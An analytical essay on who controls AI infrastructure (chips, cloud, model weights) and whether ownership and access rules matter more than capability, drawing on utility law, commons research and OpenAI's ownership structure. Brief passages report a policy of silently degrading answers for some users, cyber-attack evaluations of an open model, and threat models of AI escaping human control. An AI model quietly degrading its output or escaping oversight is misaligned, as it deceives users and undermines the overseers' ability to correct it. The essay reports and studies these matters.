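# Shared control of AI infrastructure: what public utilities and commons show

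## What AI infrastructure is and who controls it

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, electricity, data, model weights and access interfaces that people use to build and run AI systems. At an infrastructure summit in Washington on 11 March 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, said the company foresees a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" and people will "buy it from us on a meter". The quotations are from Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. Lichtenberg (2026) covered the appearance the next day in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*.

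Metering means charging customers for the amount they use. A public utility provides an essential service and is legally required to serve the people in its area, treat customers alike and charge reasonable prices. A shopkeeper with a coin-operated photocopier charges by use but can still turn a customer away or double the price. Many British homes have no water meter and pay a fixed yearly charge, yet the water company must still supply them.

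Altman also said that if OpenAI runs short of compute (processing capacity for training or running AI models), either it cannot sell the service, or the price rises and the service goes to rich people, or society starts centrally planning who gets what, which he thinks almost always goes badly. His remedy is to build enough capacity to eliminate the shortage. Later in the interview he said that neither companies nor a government should impose their will on how people use AI, and that the limits should come out of the democratic process. In neither passage did he propose a duty to serve or a limit on price. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* interpreted the word "utility" as a tacit admission that the business will need public subsidy. Subsidy is separate from a utility's duties, since a firm can have either without the other.

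People who want utility-style duties for AI, or shared ownership of it, usually rely on the broader claim that the rules on who owns the infrastructure, who may use it and how its users coordinate matter more than the systems' capabilities.

### The layers

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) split the industry into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. Their example is a user asking ChatGPT for a joke. ChatGPT is an application that uses the model GPT-4, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. Customers see the applications, and new ones appear constantly, so the argument about control is mostly about the other three layers.

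Chips do the arithmetic for AI models. Data centres house the chips, cool them and wire them together, and cloud companies rent out time on the chips over the network. Electricity runs the chips and the cooling. Data is the text, images and code from which a model learns, and model weights are the file of numbers that training produces. Interfaces let other people use the models. An application programming interface (API) lets a developer's program send requests to a model that stays on its owner's machines, while a model hub often lets developers download the weights and run or alter the model themselves.

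### Who holds how much

Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's supply most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a short digest of industry estimates. These figures group chips by the company that designed them, and manufacturing may be even more concentrated. Altman remarked at the summit that TSMC can do things nobody else in the world can.

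Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. It measures compute in "H100-equivalents", converting each chip into a number of Nvidia's H100s based on its top speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone has roughly 25%, largely in chips of its own design. The dataset does not cover every owner, and the missing chips probably belong mostly to smaller holders, so 71% may be a little high, but the five companies would hold a clear majority even if the true figure were ten points lower.

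The cloud market is slightly less concentrated. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) gives Synergy Research Group's latest figures. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% of a market worth $168 billion that quarter. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, 2%. The top three together had 61%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share at 63% a year earlier, 62% in 2024 and 61% in 2023. Their share has therefore hardly changed in three years, while the big owners' share of AI chips rose by eight points in less than two.

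I would not read much contradiction into this, since the two series measure different things.

Synergy counts what customers pay for cloud services, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of that, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Meta owns many chips but has no public cloud business, so it does not appear in Synergy's ranking. Epoch's series is the better guide to who controls AI compute, although it stops at the end of 2025.

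Spending since then points to the same few companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' guidance for 2026 and gets $720–740 billion for four of them: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five large tech companies as high as $828 billion. These sums include other capital projects, but most of the money goes to AI, and the four-company total is roughly three times what it was two years ago, according to New York Times reporting cited in IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

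The companies that train the best-known models often rent their hardware from cloud providers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), so the order at the top is uncertain. The five medians total about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million in May, so even allowing for the different dates, well over half was outside these laboratories.

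The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity at the start of 2026, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Altman spoke of "gigawatt campuses", including one in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI was training a model. One such campus at full power would use roughly half as much as OpenAI's entire fleet did at the end of 2025, which Epoch put at about 1.9 gigawatts. Altman also listed turbines, transformers, memory factories and data centre construction as bottlenecks for the industry at different times.

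Data is harder to express as a market share, because much of it is on the open web and several companies can train on the same page. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) treats data as a chokepoint wherever proprietary formats or exclusive licences keep newcomers out. For models, it cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech, who found that closed models, whose weights the owner keeps private, account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Those percentages do not show how many firms share the closed part. Brookings attributes the gap between closed and open models to the cost of switching. For example, when OpenAI changed its GPT-3.5 interface, hundreds of applications faced expensive migrations. Quality presumably explains some of the gap too, since open models have tended to trail the best closed ones.

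Google designs chips, owns more AI compute than anyone else, rents out cloud capacity and trains frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability available. Several of its apparent challengers depend on similar companies. *Artificial Power* (AI Now Institute, 2025), a report sharply critical of the industry, notes that Microsoft backs OpenAI and that Amazon and Google back Anthropic. It also calls the boom a bubble and the power that rests on it inflated. Demand has held up better than that prediction suggested, with cloud spending up 55% in a year. But Amazon's finances are under strain, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. Few companies could carry a deficit of that size, which is one reason to expect the top of the market to stay small. Another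 is Narechania's argument that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower cost than two.

### What kind of good each layer is

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep people from using it at reasonable cost. A sandwich has both properties, while a lighthouse beam has neither, because a second ship takes no light from the first and the keeper cannot switch the beam off for just one ship. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good.

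| | Excludable | Hard to exclude people from |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private goods: chip time, space in a data centre, electricity | Common-pool resources: a fishery is the usual example |
| **Not rival** | Club goods: closed model weights, private datasets | Public goods: published weights, text on the open web, published interface standards |

Compute is rival, because an hour on a chip that runs one company's training job is an hour that nobody else can have. It is also excludable, because the cloud provider can refuse a customer by closing an account. Rivalry depends on scarcity, since another user on a half-empty cluster takes almost nothing from the others. Compute is scarce at present. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", a remark that Chittum quotes. Altman hopes to flood the market, which would make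 compute much less rival in practice and rationing less important. A supplier could still refuse a customer it disliked or favour its own products, because abundance would not make compute less excludable.

Model weights differ from chips because any number of people can hold copies of the same file without making any copy worse. The file is excludable, and therefore a club good, while its owner keeps it on a private server. Once the owner publishes it and others have downloaded it, it becomes a public good, and the owner has no practical way to recall the copies. Data can also change from a club good to a public good when a company releases it from its archive onto the open web.

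An API falls into two cells of the table. A developer who pays for a request gets the use of weights, which are not rival, and chip time, which is. Metering tracks chip time most directly, since longer answers and more reasoning take more computation. Publishing the weights makes only that layer freely available. Anyone can have the file, but running a large model still takes chips and power, which remain private goods that somebody has to pay for. Most of this equipment fits poorly in the common-pool cell because its owner can exclude others, and only some shared arrangements resemble the fishery.

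### Ownership, access and coordination

The type of good does not settle who should control it. Private companies, city governments and customers' associations all run electricity networks. They do so under different rules, and it helps to distinguish three kinds. Ownership rules determine who has the final say over an asset and who receives its income. Access rules determine who may use it, at what price and on what conditions. Coordination rules determine how several owners or users make joint decisions, share scarce capacity and resolve conflicts.

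A block of flats might have one boiler, which the landlord owns. Each flat pays a fixed monthly fee for heat, and a residents' committee decides the heating hours and what to do when the boiler cannot warm every floor at once.

Suppose the landlord sells the boiler to a heating company, which takes over the existing contracts and keeps the committee. Only ownership has changed. The company now receives the profit and decides whether to scrap the boiler, but the residents pay the same fee and follow the same timetable. Or suppose the landlord keeps the boiler and fits a meter in every flat. Access has changed, because each household now pays for the heat it uses, but the owner and the committee are the same. Finally, the committee might drop its rule that the lower floors get heat first on very cold days and let the floors take turns. The owner and the price would stay the same, but the top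 floor would sometimes get heat first.

Altman's meter is one part of an access rule. It sets how people pay, but not whom OpenAI must serve, who owns the data centres or who gets served first in a shortage.

AI companies already change one kind of rule without changing the others. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX has begun renting out part of its data-centre capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. SpaceX still owns the machines, but two competitors can now use some of them. Coordination is less developed. Altman said that when he visited India, companies there pressed him on how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it, and wanted to settle the matter before he left the room. Each company was negotiating with the supplier for its own access, and there was no equivalent of the residents' committee.

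## Whether rules of control matter more than capability

An Indian company that reserves capacity from OpenAI has to consider both what the model can do and the terms on which the company can use it. Some people think these terms, the rules of control, usually matter more than capability. As stated, this claim is too vague to check because it leaves open which outcome they mean and how much more capable the systems might become.

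### Making the claim exact

The claim that rules of control matter more than capability is most plausible for shared gains, meaning the benefits of AI to people who own none of the infrastructure. A model that designs a better drug does not help patients who cannot get the drug. Political power depends on relative position, so a better model can upset the balance if only one company or army has it, but may leave it roughly unchanged if everyone does. Access rules and the size of the lead therefore both matter a great deal for political power. The claim is weakest for safety, because a system that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous under many different owners, and sharing it widely increases the number of people who could misuse it.

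The range of capability matters too. Asking whether length or width matters more to the area of a rectangle makes no sense until someone says how much each can change. The same goes for capability and rules if they multiply each other, as in this illustration, which is the author's own and uses invented numbers. Let B be the average benefit to people who own none of the infrastructure:

B = V × a × (1 − k)

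V is the value an AI system creates for each user, a is the share of people with access, and k is the share of that value the owners keep. Capability raises V. Access rules mostly affect a, while ownership rules and price limits mostly affect k.

| Case | V | a | k | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 12 |
| Value doubles | 200 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 24 |
| Better rules, same system | 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 48 |
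| Value rises tenfold | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 120 |
| Everyone has access, owners keep nothing | 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Value rises tenfold, owners keep 97% | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 12 |

Better rules raise B more than a doubling of V does, but less than a tenfold rise. From this starting point, even perfect rules can multiply B by at most 8.3, which is a little over three doublings of V. Someone who expects AI to become a hundred times more valuable should therefore care more about capability, as long as a and k stay the same. But a and k might change, as in the last row, where the owners absorb the whole tenfold gain and everyone else is back at 12. B is zero, however good the system is, if nobody outside the owners has access or if the owners keep everything.

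The formula also treats the three quantities as independent. Owners who expect to keep less may invest less, which would lower V. With a at 0.8 and k at 0.4, V would have to fall from 100 to 25 before non-owners were worse off than at the start. This margin is wide, but it would be narrower if the starting rules were already decent.

The claim that rules of control matter more than capability is best read as a bet that, over the next few doublings of value and while people remain in control of the systems, changes in the rules can do more for non-owners than changes in capability can. Its defenders need three premises. Capability has to spread quickly, so that a technical lead does not alone decide the outcome. The same capability has to produce different results under different rules. And the rules have to be easier to set before the owners become entrenched, or there would be no reason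 to worry about them now.

### How fast capability spreads

The usual measure of the spread of AI capability is the lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This lag is the number of months an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's performance.

Since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of about 4.4 months, using data from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The newest figures are from 3 December, when Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

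The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model looked only two months behind on the benchmarks its developer chose. Much of the difference comes from tests that developers cannot see in advance. DeepSeek scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language. Developers presumably tune their models, intentionally or not, to the tests they know about.

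The newsletter Interconnects objects to both CAISI's and Epoch's methods because they run every model in a simple standard set-up. Developers train their models to work inside particular coding tools, so neither method measures what a programmer would get in practice. Interconnects interprets Epoch's index as showing a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Nearly all of these estimates fall between three and eight months, and none suggests that a closed model's general abilities stay exclusive for years.

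Prices for a given level of performance have fallen as well. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Better algorithms account for a factor of about 3, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell faster, by a factor of 40 a year. Epoch's estimates range from 9 to 900 depending on the level of performance, and it is unsure whether the fastest declines will last because they are so recent.

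In figures from 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro's price advantage depends heavily on the model it is compared with. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, making Opus about 45 times as expensive. But when CAISI compared the same DeepSeek model with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

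Open models get cheap partly because any company with servers can offer them. Competition among those hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes. Some capable models can also run outside data centres. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

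#### The frontier itself may not spread

All this concerns systems that are no longer the best available. The price of running frontier models is rising because they are bigger and reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it goes up by between 3 and 18 times a year.

A model can also be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable, if the frontier moves far enough in that time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, another average of benchmarks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Raschka puts the same Kimi model only 93 days behind. In September Mozilla reported a gap of just three points on an earlier version of the index, although a change of method explains some of the widening.

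The gap matters most in fields where the best system wins. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports hacking tests that the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3, an earlier Kimi model. The institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a model behind the frontier can still do harm.

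If the goal is to share the gains from AI, the reply is that most useful work does not need a frontier model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. A small accounting firm that gets last spring's best model at a tenth of the price loses very little. The reply is much weaker for political power and safety, because six months may be enough for the leader to use its advantage.

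Rules affect the lag, which complicates the argument for both sides. The US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in Asian data centres, and Western developers made it harder to train a rival on their models' outputs (distillation). Tom's Hardware reports estimates that these measures together could stretch the lag to nine months. Owners' decisions also affect it. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed from April and then released an open version, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*. The Manhattan Institute proposes that companies seeking protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security should have to publish capable open models on a schedule, after independent risk tests.

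This supports the view that rules matter, but it also means that rapid spread is not a fixed property of the technology. A government that uses open models to limit the leaders' power depends on Meta and a handful of Chinese companies to keep publishing them. It also needs chips to run them, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

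### The same technology with different results

Factories gained little from electricity until their owners reorganised production around it. In 1900, about two decades after the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this history to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, and they gained almost nothing. The gains came when they gave every machine its own motor, which let them remove the shafts, move into lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

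David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the acceleration of productivity in American manufacturing after the First World War to this new kind of factory. The dynamo was decades old by then, which is good evidence that capability alone does not produce results. It is weaker evidence about rules of control, because the factory's layout changed while the same people could own it before and after.

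In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread a general technology through the whole economy, even when a rival led in the newest industries. Germany was ahead in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine-based manufacturing further. In the formula's terms, a country with a lower V can come out ahead through a higher a. However, Ding is explaining national economic power, and a country can spread a technology to every firm while most of the income still goes to the firms' owners.

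Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson address that second problem in *Power and Progress* (2023). In one of their medieval cases, a churchman named Herbert built a windmill on his own land near Bury St Edmunds, and the abbot forced him to take it down because it threatened the income of the abbey's mills. Wind power worked equally well for both men, but only the abbot had the right to charge for grinding. They also describe early industrial Britain, where output grew for decades while most workers' wages barely rose, until unions and wider voting rights gave workers more leverage. That case is harder to interpret because technology was changing at the same time, and Acemoglu and Johnson stress that later machines increased demand for workers by creating new kinds of work.

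#### Natural resources and institutions

The closest thing to a statistical test comes from research on countries rich in oil, diamonds and other natural resources. These countries have often grown slowly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argue in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* that the curse depends on institutions.

In their model, entrepreneurs choose between running a productive business and grabbing a share of the resource income, through corruption for example. A number between 0 and 1, written λ, describes the institutions. It is the resource income that a producer gets for each unit that a grabber gets. At 0 the grabbers take everything, and at 1 grabbing has no advantage. Everyone chooses production if λ is at or above the threshold

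λ* = R / (R + Nπ)

where R is the country's resource income, N the number of entrepreneurs and π the profit each would make if all of them produced. If resource income is a quarter of total production profits, λ has to be at least 0.2. If it is half, λ has to be at least 0.33. A bigger prize requires better institutions. Below the threshold an extra barrel of oil makes the country poorer, because it draws more people out of production, and each one who leaves also shrinks the market for the producers who remain.

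Mehlum and colleagues then looked at growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They scored institutions from 0 to 1 using the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that the government would break its contracts. They estimated that raising resource exports from zero to the whole of national income would change annual growth by −14.34 + 15.40 × the institutional score, in percentage points. A more realistic increase, of a tenth of national income, would slow growth by about 0.66 percentage points a year in a country scoring 0.5. The effect disappears at a score of 0.93, which 15 of the 87 countries reached.

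This supports fairly strongly the idea that the same windfall can help or hurt depending on the rules. But even with a perfect score for institutions, the extra tenth adds only about 0.1 percentage points a year, so good institutions mostly prevented harm in these data. The interaction between resources and institutions also falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance without the African countries.

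A bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that the score rewards secure property and honest administration, so a government that forced data-centre owners to share their capacity might well lose points for expropriation risk. Another problem is that the outcome is total growth, which can rise while non-owners get nothing.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies technology and work, comes closer to the question of concentrated control in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025). He compares the Soviet Union's centrally run computer industry with Silicon Valley and credits American antitrust action against IBM and AT&T with opening the market to newcomers. The history is useful, but the two systems differed in much more than who controlled the computers. His evidence from AI is now out of date. He cited language models' score of about 5% on the ARC reasoning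 benchmark as a sign that large-scale, centralised training was not enough. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version.

#### Capability can buy the rules

So far the rules have been treated as independent of the technology. But someone who controls a very profitable technology can spend the profits on changing the rules. Mehlum and colleagues cite the example of Mobutu, whose income from Congo's copper and diamonds helped keep him in power. Their companion article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), describes a "double resource curse", in which resources do more damage where institutions are bad and also make those institutions worse. If AI works like this, k rises with V, and the last row of the table is closer to what will happen than the fourth.

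Owners can also change the rules for their customers without legislation. Anthropic had a policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when the user seemed to be training a competing system. It reversed the policy after researchers complained, according to *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay from July 2026. The essay criticizes Anthropic for assuming the decision was its own to make.

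Wealth does not always override the rules, however. In the 87-country data, resource abundance correlates only weakly with the quality of institutions. Botswana drew 40% of its national income from diamonds and had the fastest growth in the world from 1965, which other economists attribute to its good institutions. Still, the objection limits the claim that rules matter more than capability. If capability shapes the rules, it cannot be ignored, because rules that hold against a company worth a billion dollars may not hold against one worth several trillion. The threshold in the model also rises with the prize.

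### Whether early rules are cheaper

A rule requiring a data centre's owner to serve all customers alike, if adopted before construction, only changes the terms on which investors decide whether to build. Once investors have built the centre, borrowed against it and signed exclusive contracts, the same rule takes away income they paid for, and they will lobby, sue or ask for compensation. By then, their customers also face the cost of switching.

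Brookings uses this reasoning to urge governments to act before bottlenecks "harden into gatekeepers". It says that today's large internet platforms argued for open access to broadband networks while they were small, then closed off their own systems once they dominated. *Concentration of power in AI* describes an earlier period, when telephone and computer companies had strong reasons to make the network closed. The network stayed open because of decisions by individuals. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. For AI, the early period may already be ending, given how much the largest companies are spending.

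Acting early is difficult because people can easily change a young technology but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, the technology has become hard to change. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A regulator who had written detailed rules for AI in 2022 would probably have missed agents that work for hours on their own. Early rules can also help the wrong companies, since Google can easily afford a licence that costs millions but a new company cannot.

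Rules that come late sometimes work too. Frey's own examples, IBM and AT&T, were dominant long before the government acted. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the company split up in 1984, about a century after its founding.

That example can support either side, because ten years is a long wait in a field where closed models hold their lead for only months. A reasonable compromise is to decide early about things that are hard to undo, such as exclusive long-term contracts, and leave the details until more is known. But this premise has the least evidence, because the internet is a single success described in hindsight, and nobody in these debates has measured how much worse it is to set a rule late than early.

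### If AI escapes control or replaces labour

Every argument so far assumes that the owners control their systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this assumption for the most capable systems. They expect that a machine much smarter than people, built with anything like current methods, would pursue goals that nobody chose and kill everyone in the process. If they are right, it would not matter whether a company, a cooperative or a parliament owned the data centre, or how fairly the shares were distributed.

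If they are right, the claim fails above some level of capability, and no improvement in a or k can repair it. One can reply that their forecast is disputed, and that rules still matter until capability reaches that level. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building such machines, enforced by monitoring anyone who holds more than a small number of advanced chips. That is a rule about who may use AI infrastructure, but its purpose is to keep capability below a limit. Sharing the infrastructure fairly would not serve that purpose unless the many new holders also agreed to stay below the limit.

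Failure could also be more gradual. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, observes that governments and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do the work and the fighting, governments and companies have less reason to treat people well, even if no system ever disobeys an order. People could keep the right to vote and the right to bargain but gain little from using them.

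*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) makes the comparison with oil explicit. A ruler who lives on oil income has little reason to educate the population. It predicts that a state or company that lives on AI income will have even less. In the formula, a law may set k at 0.4 while the owners keep 0.9 because nobody can make them comply.

Norway is the standard example of how institutions can outlast a government's dependence on its people's taxes, at least for a few decades. It was one of Europe's poorest countries in 1900 and is now one of its richest, thanks first to timber, fish and hydroelectric power and then to oil and gas. The oil money did not end its democracy or its welfare state. But Norwegians built those institutions before the oil arrived, when employers and the state needed ordinary people, and they can still strike today. Nobody has observed a country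 in which the government needs almost nobody's labour.

This is a better reason for setting rules early than the cost of undoing contracts. Workers who can still stop production by staying at home can demand something lasting in return for going to work, such as public equity stakes in the AI companies or a veto over how the data centres operate. Once machines do the work, they could no longer back such demands by striking.

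## Ownership as a bundle of separate rights

Bargaining for a public equity stake is very different from bargaining for a veto over data centres, although people call both ownership. A shareholder can collect dividends for decades without deciding anything, while a tenant makes daily decisions about a flat that someone else owns.

### Seven rights

Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, political scientists who studied fisheries and other shared resources, split ownership into five rights in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992). Different people can hold different rights.

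- Access is the right to enter the resource, such as going out on a lake or having an account with a model's owner.
- Withdrawal is the right to take its products, such as fish or a model's answers.
- Management is the right to regulate how people use the resource and to improve it. A fishing association sets the season, and an AI laboratory decides what its model will refuse to do.
- Exclusion is the right to decide who gets access and whether they can pass it on.
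- Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

Someone with only the rights of access and withdrawal is an authorised user, like a ChatGPT subscriber, while a full owner holds all five rights. People can also hold a right in practice that the law never gave them. Lobster fishers in Maine, for example, kept strangers out of their harbour's waters by custom, and sometimes by cutting the strangers' traps loose.

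For companies, the list needs two more rights. The right to income is a claim on the money left after the company has paid its bills. Residual control is the right to decide whatever no contract or law covers. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) and Hart and John Moore (1990) treated residual control as the core of ownership, because nobody can write a contract that covers every situation.

Suppose a laboratory could spend $30 million adapting its software to one data centre, which would save $50 million later (the numbers are invented). The laboratory and the cloud company it deals with cannot describe the software in advance, so they will bargain over the savings afterwards. If the cloud company owns the data centre, it can refuse to run the software until the laboratory gives up, for example, half the savings. The laboratory would then spend $30 million to save $25 million, so it would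 not invest. If the laboratory owned the data centre, it would keep the full $50 million, so it would invest. But the cloud company would then have less reason to make its own investments. In this theory, ownership should therefore go to the side whose investment matters more.

OpenAI and Microsoft faced a gap of this kind. Their 2019 deal made Microsoft's Azure the only cloud OpenAI could run on. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, relations worsened as OpenAI needed more computing than Microsoft could provide, and the two companies reached a new agreement in October 2025 after almost a year of difficult talks.

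### Who holds which right at OpenAI

That agreement turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and removed the cap on investors' profits. According to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares and Microsoft holds 27%, but only the Foundation appoints the board.

| Right | OpenAI Foundation | Other investors and staff | Microsoft (cloud partner) | Chip suppliers | US government |
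|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and withdrawal | No special right | None from their shares | Licence to use models and products until 2032 | None | As a customer |
| Management | Through the board and a safety committee that can halt releases | None | Only what its contracts give it | Indirect, through the chips they deliver | Through law and pressure |
| Exclusion | Through the board | None | Over its own data centres | Over scarce chips | Export controls, requests to limit releases |
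| Alienation | Through the board | Can sell their own shares | Can sell its own shares | None | Can challenge a sale or merger |
| Income | About 26% of shares | About 47% of shares | About 27% of shares, plus contract payments | Payment for chips | Taxes |
| Residual control | Through the board | None | Over its own data centres | Over their own production | Can change the law |

The columns overlap slightly because Nvidia also holds OpenAI shares. The percentages have probably fallen since October 2025 because OpenAI keeps issuing new shares. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* reports a recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, at which a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion. Slashdot's headline *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) values the nonprofit's holdings at about half that, which suggests an older valuation, a smaller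 stake, or both.

The income row also needs qualifying, because Microsoft currently receives money from OpenAI through its contracts rather than its shares. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so shareholders had no profit to claim. In the same quarter, Microsoft booked about $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI, before Microsoft's own costs, through cloud services and a share of OpenAI's sales.

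Formal control can also fail. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, as it had the right to do. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had no vote on the board. Hart and Moore's theory that owning machines gives power over people who cannot work without them helps to explain this. Microsoft was offering the staff other machines, which weakened the board's power over them.

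The government, meanwhile, exercises the right to exclude without owning a share. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. The government had also placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, but lifted the controls after negotiations.

### Who should own an enterprise

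In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann asks which of the groups that deal with a firm should own it. The candidates are investors, workers, customers and suppliers. Whichever group owns the firm, the others have to deal with it by contract. Hansmann's answer is to choose the owner j for which this sum is smallest:

total cost = O(j) + the sum of M(i, j) over every other group i

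O(j) is group j's cost of owning the firm, and M(i, j) is group i's cost of contracting with the firm when group j owns it. Contracting costs are high for people who face a monopoly, cannot easily switch, or cannot judge what they are buying. Ownership costs are high when the owners cannot monitor the managers, cannot bear the risk, or want different things. Hansmann puts particular weight on differences among owners. Lawyers can own their firm together because they do similar work and want similar things from it, whereas an airline's pilots, mechanics and cabin crew would argue over pay rises.

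Investors do well on this test because they hand over money long before they see a return, and nearly all of them want a higher share price. Customers of AI companies have a growing case for ownership as switching gets harder, and user-owned cooperatives try to act on that case. The general public has the strongest complaint but would have the most difficulty acting as an owner, because its members want different things: a retired shareholder wants the dividend, a translator wants slower automation, and a town beside a data centre wants cheaper electricity.

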